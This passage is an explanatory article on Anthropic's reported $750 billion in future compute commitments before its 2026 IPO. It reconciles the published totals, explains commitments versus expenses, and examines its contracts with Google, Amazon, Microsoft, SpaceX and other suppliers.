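# Anthropic's reported $750 billion in future computing costs and the gap between its revenue and its spending

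## What did The Wall Street Journal report?

On October 20, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, could spend as much as $750 billion on compute in the coming years. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models need, or access to them bought as a service. Reporter Anissa Gardizy took the figure from an unpublished draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic was preparing an initial public offering (IPO) for November.

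In the same draft, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. That figure is not directly comparable to the $750 billion, which covers many years of costs and includes deals that Anthropic had not yet made. Some commentators thought the gap between the two figures could spoil the offering.

### What the $750 billion contains

About $450 billion of the $750 billion is for cloud computing agreements, under which Anthropic rents capacity in other companies' data centres over the next seven to ten years. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an issue of the newsletter AI: Reset to Zero published the day after the Journal's story, listed $111 billion for Google Cloud, $110 billion for Amazon Web Services, $31 billion for Microsoft and up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, two newer companies that rent out Nvidia's chips. That leaves about $112 billion for other cloud suppliers.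 Most of the $450 billion is noncancelable, so Anthropic cannot simply end the contracts early.

Anthropic also committed more than $160 billion to lease TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, through the chip company Broadcom. Together with the cloud agreements, this brought its signed commitments to just over $600 billion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 compute plans are ‘highly uncertain’, analyst says*, cited the news site Axios for the same total of more than $600 billion in infrastructure costs that Anthropic already faced. The rest of the headline figure, up to $150 billion, was for deals still under negotiation, which Anthropic could have abandoned without owing anything.

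So about a fifth of the $750 billion was not under contract. The parts add up to $760 billion, but they are imprecise, since one is given as "about" a figure, another as "more than" and the last as "up to". Some of the signed commitments are not firm either. The phrase "most of them noncancelable" implies that some of the cloud agreements can be canceled, and a contract can also let the buyer out if the supplier delivers late.

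Spread evenly over seven to ten years, $450 billion is between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, or six to nine times the $7.3 billion Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. Comparing the whole $750 billion with that one year's spending gives a factor of about a hundred, which is misleading because the total covers more than one year. The Journal gave the period for the $750 billion only as "the coming years", so any annual figure for it would be a guess.

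### Who had seen the draft

The Journal saw the draft first. Echo Wang of Reuters then reviewed it and reported the loss and the compute spending for the first half of the year, in a story that KSL ran as *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion* (2026). For future spending, Wang's story did not include the $750 billion but gave "at least $518 billion over a decade", a figure Reuters had already published in September. The $750 billion and its breakdown therefore rest on the Journal's reading of the draft. Bloomberg and Axios both cited the Journal, and Dina noted that The Next Web had not seen the draft, so their articles do not independently confirm the figure.

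The Journal's article appears accurate where it can be checked. Anthropic published its prospectus six days later, and *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported the same first-half revenue and $80.7 billion net loss that the Journal had found in the draft. About $72 billion of that loss was an accounting charge for the increased value of bonds that can convert into Anthropic shares, and is unrelated to computing costs. The $750 billion figure is harder to confirm because Anthropic left its total committed spending blank in the public version. Reporters who worked from that version arrived at other totals, such as the one in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

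Anthropic declined to comment on the draft, according to Parekh, and did not respond to Reuters. This means little, because US securities law restricts what a company may say in public while it has a share sale pending.

Some later coverage lost part of the report's meaning. Li (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO spotlight falls on its potential US$750 billion AI compute tab*, described the entire sum as "potential computing commitments", which is defensible, though a hurried reader will overlook the word "potential". *WSJ*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, was less accurate. It first gives the $450 billion of cloud payments, then reports that Anthropic could also spend $750 billion on additional capacity. Anyone who took that literally would add the two and get $1.2 trillion, but the $450 billion is part of the $750 billion. EconoTimes' *WSJ Reports Anthropic's Potential AI Computing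 Spend Could Reach $750 Billion* (2026) was more careful and noted that the estimate was not a finalised spending plan.

### What Anthropic sells, and why it needs compute twice over

Anthropic sells access to Claude. Individuals pay for subscriptions, businesses pay to build the models into their own software, and programmers use Claude Code, an assistant that writes and edits code. Claude Code's popularity has helped the company's sales a good deal. Each time a customer sends a request, a computer in a data centre runs the model and sends back the answer.

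Before any of that can happen, the model has to be trained. A model like Claude is a vast collection of numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly while the model processes enormous amounts of text and practice tasks. For a leading model, this takes many thousands of chips and weeks or months of work before any customer pays for it. Researchers also run experiments to find out what to train next, and many of those lead nowhere. In an August Bloomberg story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), people familiar with the matter said Anthropic and its rivals were grappling with the very high cost of building more advanced systems.

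Serving customers also costs money. The model computes each reply piece by piece, so every question uses chip time, and longer answers use more.

Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving users of Claude, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). This split matters for the $750 billion because the cost of serving customers rises and falls with sales, so it mostly comes with revenue, while Anthropic chooses to spend on research now in the hope of a better model to sell later. In principle it could cut research if sales disappointed, but long contracts make that harder, since it would still owe money for chips it no longer wanted to use.

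### From the confidential draft to the listing

A US prospectus is the main part of a registration statement called Form S-1, or "S-1" for short. In it, the company must disclose its accounts, its important contracts and everything it thinks could go wrong, and it is legally liable for material misstatements. This kind of disclosure was new for Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) pointed out that as late as September, no public document contained audited figures for the company's growth and margins. Outsiders relied on leaks and the company's own announcements.

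The SEC lets a company submit its first drafts confidentially, so that SEC staff can request changes before competitors and investors see the text. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had done this and now had "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review". It had not yet set the number of shares or the price. The draft the Journal saw in October was a later version.

The company must make its confidential filing public at least 15 days before it starts its roadshow, the round of meetings at which it and its banks pitch the shares to investors. Bloomberg expected the roadshow in the week of November 9, and Anthropic (2026) filed its public S-1 on October 26, early enough for a roadshow to start on November 10. On November 2, the company filed a revised version with some new figures. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, under the symbol ANT. By the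 next morning, Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, was already discussing when the company would stop needing new money from investors and suppliers.

The prospectus has several versions, and their numbers differ. A figure from the October draft may not match the one in the public S-1, and the amendment changed some figures again. The public S-1 contains audited accounts for 2023 to 2025 and unaudited figures for the first half of 2026.

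### Commitment, expense, cash and capital expenditure

The day after the Journal's story, Parekh wrote that Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than its compute costs. Five days later Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, wrote that the massive revenue of the AI giants was not keeping pace with their spending. The two claims may not conflict. Parekh compared revenue with compute expense over the same months, while Primack was explaining why AI companies need new investment, which depends on all the cash they must find, now and later. In much of the argument over Anthropic's finances, people use "spending" to mean several different quantities.

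An invented example shows the difference. Larkspur, a small company, runs a translation service. On December 31, 2026, it signs a three-year contract for computing capacity at $10 million a year, starting the next day. It must pay $15 million of the $30 million total in January 2027 and $7.5 million in each of 2028 and 2029. Larkspur also buys $3 million of servers in January 2027, pays for them immediately, and expects them to last three years.

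| Larkspur's compute ($ million) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment left at year-end | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Expense for the year | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Cash paid in the year | 0 | 18 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Capital expenditure (already in the cash line) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A commitment is a payment that a company has contracted to make in future. Larkspur has $30 million of commitments as soon as it signs, before it has used any chips or paid anything. An expense is a cost that accountants charge against revenue in the period when the company uses what it is paying for, regardless of when it pays. Larkspur's expense is therefore a steady $11 million, made up of $10 million for the rented capacity and a third of the price of the servers. Cash follows the payment schedule, so 2027 strains Larkspur's cash even though its expense stays the same. Capital expenditure, or capex,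 is money spent on buildings and equipment that the company will own, here the $3 million for servers.

Larkspur's cash payments and expenses both total $33 million over the three years, as they must, but they can differ widely in any single year. If someone asks on New Year's Day 2027 how much Larkspur is spending on compute, $30 million, $11 million, $18 million and $3 million are all honest answers. Adding them together would be a mistake, because they mostly cover the same chips.

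If Larkspur lost half its customers in 2028 and left half of the rented chips idle, it would still owe the $7.5 million under a take-or-pay contract, in which the buyer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic has terms of this kind with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Parekh's account of the Journal's story. A take-or-pay contract might still let the buyer cancel, for example after a year's notice.

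If Larkspur rented particular machines and controlled how they ran, instead of buying a service, its accountants would treat the contract as a lease. Once the machines were ready, the lease would go on the balance sheet as both an asset (the right to use them) and a debt. Until then, it would appear only in the notes to the accounts. A company can therefore take on enormous lease commitments for chips and buildings that don't exist yet, while its balance sheet hardly changes.

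Anthropic has done this. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) takes its figures from the public S-1. Capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, which is tiny for a company of this size, because other companies own most of the buildings and chips that Anthropic uses. Compute expense was the $8.9 billion already mentioned. At the end of June, Anthropic also had about $265.6 billion of purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy a fixed or minimum amount of a service, and about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The Journal's $600 billion of signed deals belongs with these last two amounts. Like Larkspur's $30 million, it covers years of future bills, so comparing it with six months of Anthropic's revenue sets those years of bills against half a year of sales.

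## Why do the published totals run from $517 billion to $895 billion?

The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* counted $517 billion of Anthropic's compute deals on September 6, 2026, six weeks before the Journal's story. By November 2 the total was $895.4 billion, and eight days later it was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of that growth came from contracts Anthropic signed during those weeks. But the totals also count different things, since some leave out whole groups of suppliers and some include money Anthropic could still decide not to spend.

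Reuters reported $518 billion from a confidential draft, in a story KSL ran as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The Journal then reported $750 billion, and after that Forlini, in Fortune, took a range of $542 billion to $567 billion from the public S-1. The first total that Anthropic itself published was $895.4 billion, in the November 2 amendment. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) compares that amendment with the original filing.

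| Total | Source and date (2026) | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | The Information, September 6 | Deals announced over 11 months | Contracts not yet announced |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, carried by KSL, September 29 | Contracts with six partners in an early draft | Other suppliers, such as Nscale and Lambda; deals under negotiation |
| Up to $750 billion | The Journal, October 20 | Signed cloud deals and chip leases in a later draft, plus deals under negotiation | Apparently, leases on buildings and power |
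| $542–567 billion | Forlini, October 26 | One group of signed deals in the S-1, plus an estimate for future TPU capacity | Unclear |
| About $832 billion | Sum of S-1 figures in Global Data Center Hub, November 3 | Commitments and leases at June 30, plus later additions | The TPU estimate; the sum may count some contracts twice |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of November 2, in Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases signed by then | Unsigned deals; probably most optional spending with SpaceX |
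| $900.9 billion | Amendment of November 10, in EconoTimes | The same, updated | The same |

### From $518 billion to $750 billion

Reuters counted six partners. The draft gave $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, about $161.2 billion for chip leases through Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) and more than $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. These add up to $518.2 billion, which accounts for the full total.

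About 80% of the $518.2 billion was noncancelable, or due whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom deals total $413.7 billion, which is also 80% of the sum, so the other 20% must be xAI and AMD. Anthropic could leave most of the xAI deals with 90 days' notice, but the sum includes the most it might pay xAI. "At least $518 billion" is therefore too strong, and the amount Anthropic could not avoid was closer to $414 billion.

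The Information's total was only about $1 billion lower than Reuters's, but this may be a coincidence, because The Information added up announced deals while Reuters read contract terms that Anthropic had not published.

The Journal's figure is $232 billion higher than Reuters', and two items account for almost all of the difference. The Journal included up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, which were not among Reuters' six partners. Adding that to Reuters' $518.2 billion gives $604.2 billion, which fits the Journal's "just over $600 billion" of signed commitments. Adding the deals still under negotiation, worth up to $150 billion, brings the total to $754 billion.

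This is a reconstruction, but it is also consistent with the breakdown that Parekh published, which leaves about $112 billion of cloud agreements without a named supplier. Reuters' amounts for xAI and AMD total $104.5 billion, which would account for most of that.

It could also explain why Reuters still gave $518 billion in October, after reviewing the later draft. Reuters may have been repeating its total for six partners, while the Journal's total covered more. Reuters had published the amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom three weeks before the Journal did, so about $414 billion of the Journal's $750 billion has a second source.

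### The layers in the public S-1

Anthropic left the total blank in its October 26 S-1 but disclosed the parts. Global Data Center Hub listed them as separate layers.

Anthropic's purchase commitments grew almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion, with terms of one to 20 years. Nearly all of the increase came from contracts with Google and Amazon, whose payment periods began in April and May respectively. The minimums in those two contracts total $221.1 billion, slightly more than the $211 billion increase, presumably because Anthropic had paid off or replaced some older commitments.

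Leases that had not yet started grew even faster, from about $50.2 billion to about $321.4 billion. They start between 2026 and 2028.

The lease figure is twice the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases that Reuters found in the draft. Unless the two documents valued those leases differently, about $160 billion of leases must be with someone else. Some could be deals with smaller suppliers that accountants class as leases, but buildings and power are the most likely explanation. The S-1 describes dedicated power and data centre arrangements with initial terms of 20 years, compared with five years for the Broadcom leases. Neither Reuters' list nor the Journal's breakdown has a line for these arrangements.

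After June 30, new or amended agreements added about $245 billion in minimum payments. Anthropic also estimated that it would need $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, but left this estimate out of its table of commitments. The upper end matches the "up to $150 billion" that the Journal described as still under negotiation, so the two may well be the same item.

Forlini's range mixes these layers and is the published total to avoid. She added the TPU estimate to a much larger group of deals, which she described as signed on December 31, 2025. The date can't be right for deals of that size, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases together came to only about $105 billion at the end of 2025. The range can't be reconciled with the other totals without knowing what the larger group measures. Forlini also called the whole range committed, although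 Anthropic did not count the TPU part as a commitment.

### Why adding the layers is risky

The purchase commitments, the unstarted leases and the later additions come to $832 billion. Adding the TPU estimate brings the total to between $957 billion and $982 billion. Global Data Center Hub warned against adding figures this way because the S-1's own measures overlap. It explained that the totals quoted after the filing differed because they measured different layers.

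Amended contracts are one likely source of overlap. Suppose Larkspur, the invented translation company from the previous section, raises its $30 million computing contract to $36 million. Someone who adds the new contract to the old one gets $66 million, but Larkspur owes only $36 million. Rijo noted that Anthropic's commitment to Google similarly rose from $114.5 billion in the S-1 to $121.3 billion in the amendment a week later, so only $6.8 billion of it is new. If any of the $245 billion added after June 30 is the full value of an amended contract, adding it to the June figures counts the old contract twice.

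The layers also come from different dates. Some leases that had not begun by June 30 started over the summer and moved onto the balance sheet, and Anthropic paid part of what it owed. The payments make little difference to a total this large, because Anthropic's entire compute expense for the third quarter was $9.9 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026).

The $832 billion sum was too low. Anthropic's own total, a week after the S-1, was $895 billion, so new contracts must have outweighed any double counting.

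### Anthropic's own total

The November 2 amendment replaced the June accounts with accounts to September 30 and filled in the blank. The $895.4 billion covers purchase commitments and leases signed "as of and after" September 30, so it includes deals from October. Substantially all of it is for compute and infrastructure. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), gave the same total in round numbers.

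Little of the growth came from the three largest cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) listed the amended minimums as $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. These add up to $276.2 billion, about $24 billion more than the $252.5 billion in the draft that Reuters saw in September. The overall total rose by $377 billion from Reuters' figure to Anthropic's.

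The November 10 amendment added another $5.5 billion and updated the payment schedule. The table below shows the amount for each period, calculated from the figures EconoTimes reported.

| When Anthropic expects the cost | Amount ($ billion) | Share of total | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 8% | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 42% | 117 |
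| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 50% | 30 |
| Total | 900.9 | 100% | |

The November 2 schedule was almost the same. It placed $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the first twelve months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) also gives the $69.8 billion figure.

The bills are heaviest from late 2027 to 2030, when they average about $117 billion a year. Spreading the $900.9 billion evenly over the 19 years to 2045 gives $47 billion a year, which is far too low for those early years, when Anthropic will be under most strain, and too high for the 2030s and 2040s.

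The purchase commitments alone rise in the same way, on a smaller scale. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the amendment's table lists $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. These amounts are much lower than the averages above because the table excludes leases that haven't started and contracts signed after September.

Scheduled payments drop after 2030 because the present contracts run out, so the drop does not mean that Anthropic expects to need less compute. The Google and Microsoft terms in Reuters' draft end in 2033, Amazon's end in 2036, and a five-year chip lease that starts in 2028 ends by 2033. If Anthropic is still growing then, it will have signed new contracts, and its bills for the 2030s will be higher than the schedule shows. Payments after 2036 are probably mostly for buildings and power.

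The dates could also slip. As Sean pointed out, Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver the capacity, so a data centre that opens a year late would delay some payments.

### How much of it is firm

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, is not a firm commitment. Cape Fear Advisors quoted wording that describes this amount as "subject to either exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions prior to commencement". Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reported the same amount.

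The $213.8 billion combines commitments that carry termination rights with commitments that depend on contingent conditions. A termination right lets one of the parties leave the contract. A contingent condition is something that must happen before the contract starts, such as the supplier raising the money to build a data centre, and Anthropic does not control it. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on a facility. Anthropic would then owe nothing for that part, but it would not get the chips either. Anthropic can cancel only part of the $213.8 billion by choice, and the published breakdown does not show how much.

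The conditions also make little difference to near-term obligations, because only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Of the $69.8 billion expected in that year, $65.5 billion, or 94%, is firm. The firm share drops to about 75% in later years.

Subtracting the whole $213.8 billion leaves $681.6 billion of firm commitments, compared with about $414 billion in Reuters' draft. The firm share fell slightly, from 80% to 76%, but the firm amount grew by nearly two thirds in the five weeks between the two reports. Some of that growth is only apparent, because Reuters' list covered fewer suppliers.

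### What the newest totals leave out

It is tempting to read $900.9 billion as a maximum, since it is the largest of the published totals. It is not one.

The total probably leaves out most of what Anthropic may pay SpaceX. Forlini found agreements in the S-1 for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX compute through 2029. At full delivery these cost about $3.1 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and after an initial period either side can end them with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic kept the agreements until September 2027, the payments it could have avoided by ending them would come to well over $4.3 billion. Anthropic expects to pay $4.3 billion that year under all its conditional or terminable arrangements combined, so the $213.8 billion can't include those payments.

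They do not seem to be in the firm part of the total either. Cape Fear Advisors put about $45.8 billion of the year's $69.8 billion under longer-term contracts. Subtracting that and the $4.3 billion leaves $19.7 billion, or a little over six months of SpaceX compute at the full rate. Anthropic could leave the first SpaceX agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May, six to eight months after September 30. The remainder is therefore consistent with a total that counts SpaceX only up to the earliest exit. In September, Reuters instead included the maximum for xAI, which made the $518 billion total more inclusive on this point.

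Some costs have no fixed amount. Global Data Center Hub reported that under some of the 20-year power arrangements, Anthropic must cover fuel costs with no cap, so a total of minimum payments excludes any rise in gas prices. The total also excludes contracts that Anthropic has yet to sign. This matters more, because its commitments and unstarted leases grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

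### What became of the $750 billion

Anthropic never published a total that matches the Journal's. The company counts only signed contracts, but about a fifth of the Journal's $750 billion was unsigned. Anthropic's $895.4 billion total from two weeks later is therefore best compared with the Journal's signed portion, just over $600 billion.

About $24 billion of that roughly $291 billion rise is new money for Google and Microsoft. Another $160 billion or so may come from existing leases that the earlier lists left out. That leaves at least $100 billion for contracts that Anthropic signed or enlarged after the draft, and more if Anthropic's own total excludes most of the SpaceX spending. More than half of the rise could therefore come from wider counting rather than new deals, though the $160 billion is an inference and nobody has published an itemised reconciliation.

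The Journal included unsigned deals, and the same method would now give a total much larger than $750 billion. If Anthropic's estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity still stands and none of it has become a signed contract, the total is between $1.03 trillion and $1.05 trillion. The Journal's "as much as" $750 billion was out of date in less than two weeks. But $750 billion is still too high as a measure of what Anthropic must pay, because only $681.6 billion was firm on November 2.

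The totals may have changed again since November 10. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, two days before its shares began trading, and offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Press coverage of the listing has not included a new figure for commitments. The next full count will probably come early in 2027, in Anthropic's annual report for 2026.

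## Whom does Anthropic pay, and which contracts can it leave?

Anthropic rents most of its compute from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. It has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, and it owes that money even if it doesn't use their chips. It can leave its SpaceX contract in 2027 by giving 90 days' notice. The contracts with Nscale, Lambda and the chipmaker AMD are less settled, because each depends on financing, a lease or a price.

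The amounts below come from Anthropic's November 2026 amendments, with three exceptions. Nscale's is from its own prospectus, AMD's is from the draft that Reuters saw in September, and Lambda's total is an estimate.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Chips | Due without use? | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google's TPUs | Yes | Serious breach by Google |
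| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon's Trainium | Yes | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Probably Nvidia's | Yes, once delivered | Serious breach, or capacity not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Nvidia's | Yes, until the notice runs out | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
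| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Six years | Nvidia's | Unclear | Depends on financing and the site |
| Lambda | About $41 billion | Unclear | Nvidia's | Unclear | $34.9 billion ends without a lease |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Unclear | AMD's | Unclear | Depends on price, financing and other terms |

### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

The take-or-pay terms with these three companies require Anthropic to pay "regardless of actual usage", according to the S-1, as quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Under the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic pays any shortfall against the minimum as a "true-up".

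According to the S-1, the true-up is subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Its effect also depends on how often the supplier compares spending with the minimum. If it does so every year, a year of low spending is expensive straight away. If it does so only over the whole term, Anthropic could use less for a while and catch up later.

Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. Anthropic can't end a contract because its own sales fall.

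Anthropic signed its contract with **Google** in March 2026 and amended it through October. In May, Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic would pay Google $200 billion over five years. The minimum in the filings is lower, at $121.3 billion over a little more than seven years, even after Anthropic enlarged the contract.

Zinner could not establish whether the $200 billion covered the same agreements as the S-1. It may have been the total payments the companies expected, while the filings give only the minimum Anthropic must pay. It may also have included some of the extra TPU capacity that Anthropic plans to take from 2028, since Google is one of the suppliers.

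The **Amazon** contract is the longest of the three and has changed least. Semafor reported it in May as $100 billion over ten years, and the filings show $110.0 billion over the same period. Since the length matches, the earlier number was probably rounded. Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium, an AI chip Amazon designs, as well as on chips from Google, Nvidia and AMD.

Amazon and Anthropic depend on each other. Sean calculated that Anthropic's $110 billion is about 19% of Amazon's cloud backlog, the work that customers have ordered but Amazon hasn't yet delivered. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon would have its own reasons to renegotiate, whatever the contract allows.

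**Microsoft.** Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, in November 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest in Anthropic on the same day, so the Azure chips are presumably Nvidia's. The commitment was about $31 billion in the draft prospectus but $44.9 billion in the S-1. Anthropic probably ordered more capacity after the drafts that the Journal and Reuters saw were written.

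Microsoft's contract gives Anthropic one more way to leave than the other two do. Microsoft delivers the capacity in blocks, or tranches, and Anthropic can cancel any tranche that Microsoft fails to deliver. Presumably Anthropic can cancel a tranche only after its delivery date has passed. Otherwise it could have cancelled almost the entire contract in early November, when the term had just begun, and it would make little sense to call $44.9 billion a minimum.

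This exit could matter soon. In late October, Microsoft told investors that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, as Sean noted. Nothing connects that delay to Anthropic's order. But if part of the order were late, Anthropic could either accept it late or refuse it, a choice it doesn't have with Google or Amazon.

Anthropic's minimum payments come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, or $34 billion in total, if spread evenly over each contract. Payments for 2027 will probably be lower, because $29.2 billion of purchase commitments are scheduled for that year.

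### SpaceX: from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion a month

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired AI data centres when it bought xAI in February 2026. It rents part of their capacity to other AI companies until xAI needs all of it for its own model, Grok.

On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity at one of these data centres, Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its prospectus, in a passage highlighted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) calculated the total from these monthly payments.

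The deal then grew quickly. The final version of SpaceX's prospectus, on June 12, listed about 325,000 chips at two sites. By September, the maximum in Anthropic's draft was $84.5 billion, and a month later it was $120.5 billion in the S-1. The two companies had by then signed and amended several agreements. The monthly price will be about $3.1 billion, two and a half times the original rate, once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. It is unclear how much of the increase pays for extra chips and how much for a higher price per chip. 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reports the same terms in the November 10 amendment.

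The first published amount, $45 billion, fairly described the deal in May. It differs from the amount in the filing mainly because the contract later changed.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found that one unnamed customer paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the third quarter, an average of $1.68 billion a month. Bloomberg reported on October 29 that the customer was Anthropic. The average falls between $1.25 billion and $3.1 billion, as expected while SpaceX was still adding capacity.

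The end date is less certain. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that at $3.1 billion a month from December, Anthropic would reach the $120.5 billion maximum in the second half of 2029. Either the agreements now run past May 2029, when the first ones were due to end, or the maximum includes some money that Anthropic doesn't expect to spend.

Neither company has to stay that long. Anthropic cannot give notice on the first of the two agreements until January 2027, or on the second until March 2027. After that, either side can end them with 90 days' notice, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. Under the June terms, the initial period was only three months, so notice would have been possible from about August 2026.

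SpaceX asked for the notice clause. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," Musk wrote on X on May 28. The next day, SEC staff asked whether SpaceX had considered making the agreements public, as a company must do with contracts on which its business substantially depends. SpaceX replied that it wasn't dependent on these, partly because either side could leave at 90 days' notice. It added that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", given the shortage.

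### What the 90-day notice is worth to Anthropic

The 90-day notice period makes the SpaceX contract much less dangerous than its headline amount of $120.5 billion suggests. Once the initial periods are over, the most Anthropic is bound to pay SpaceX at any moment is about $9.3 billion, the cost of 90 days at the full rate.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives a total of "at least" $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, but that total counts SpaceX at its maximum. Only the $269.4 billion for the other three companies is a minimum. Reuters had made the same mistake with its "at least $518 billion".

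SpaceX can use the same clause, though. Anthropic would leave when demand for Claude is weak or compute has become cheap elsewhere, whereas SpaceX would leave when compute is scarce and another customer would pay more. The clause therefore protects Anthropic if business goes badly, but if business goes well, Anthropic could lose capacity when it is hardest to replace.

Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, said on the *All-In* podcast in November that if data centres became scarce, SpaceX could cancel its agreements with Anthropic and offer new ones at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. He expected newly elected Democratic governors to end tax breaks for data centres and slow their construction. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had campaigned for a pause in approving new ones. Musk replied that the cancellation clause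 worked in both directions, since SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reported the exchange.

Palihapitiya is right about the danger but probably wrong about the price. Twice the full rate is about $74 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion comes to $68 billion a year. Unless revenue had grown a great deal by then, Anthropic could not pay the doubled rate for long and would have to give up most of the capacity.

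SpaceX would also be taking a risk. At full delivery, Anthropic's fees come to $9.3 billion a quarter, and SpaceX's total revenue in the third quarter was $14.6 billion. SpaceX could safely threaten that income only if it had another customer ready or wanted the chips for Grok. It told the SEC that it could easily find other customers, but it had a reason to be optimistic because it was arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic. A smaller price rise seems more likely than a doubling.

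Still, losing SpaceX at short notice would hurt Anthropic. Its software can move work between different types of chip, as Forlini described, but this only helps if another supplier has spare chips. According to Parekh, Anthropic disclosed in its draft prospectus that it had already asked its big cloud partners for more capacity than they were willing to provide. Those partners also build AI products and could put their own needs first.

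If SpaceX gave notice on the first possible day in January, Anthropic would lose part of its compute in April, months before most of the replacement capacity could arrive. The extra TPUs start in 2028, and Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of its conditional or terminable commitments after September 2027.

When the SpaceX capacity first came in, Anthropic used it to double some of subscribers' Claude Code usage limits, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* (2026). Losing that capacity could bring back tighter limits for subscribers. Supply is already short. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT.

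### Nscale, Lambda and AMD

With these three suppliers, the main question is whether the capacity will exist at all.

London-based **Nscale** agreed in August 2026 to supply Anthropic with 460 megawatts of capacity for six years at the Monarch Compute Campus in West Virginia, according to Kobie (2026), in *Reports*. Megawatts here measure the electricity that a data centre can draw. The campus is to use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips for Anthropic. Nscale's prospectus gives the price as up to $44.6 billion, which press reports round to $45 billion.

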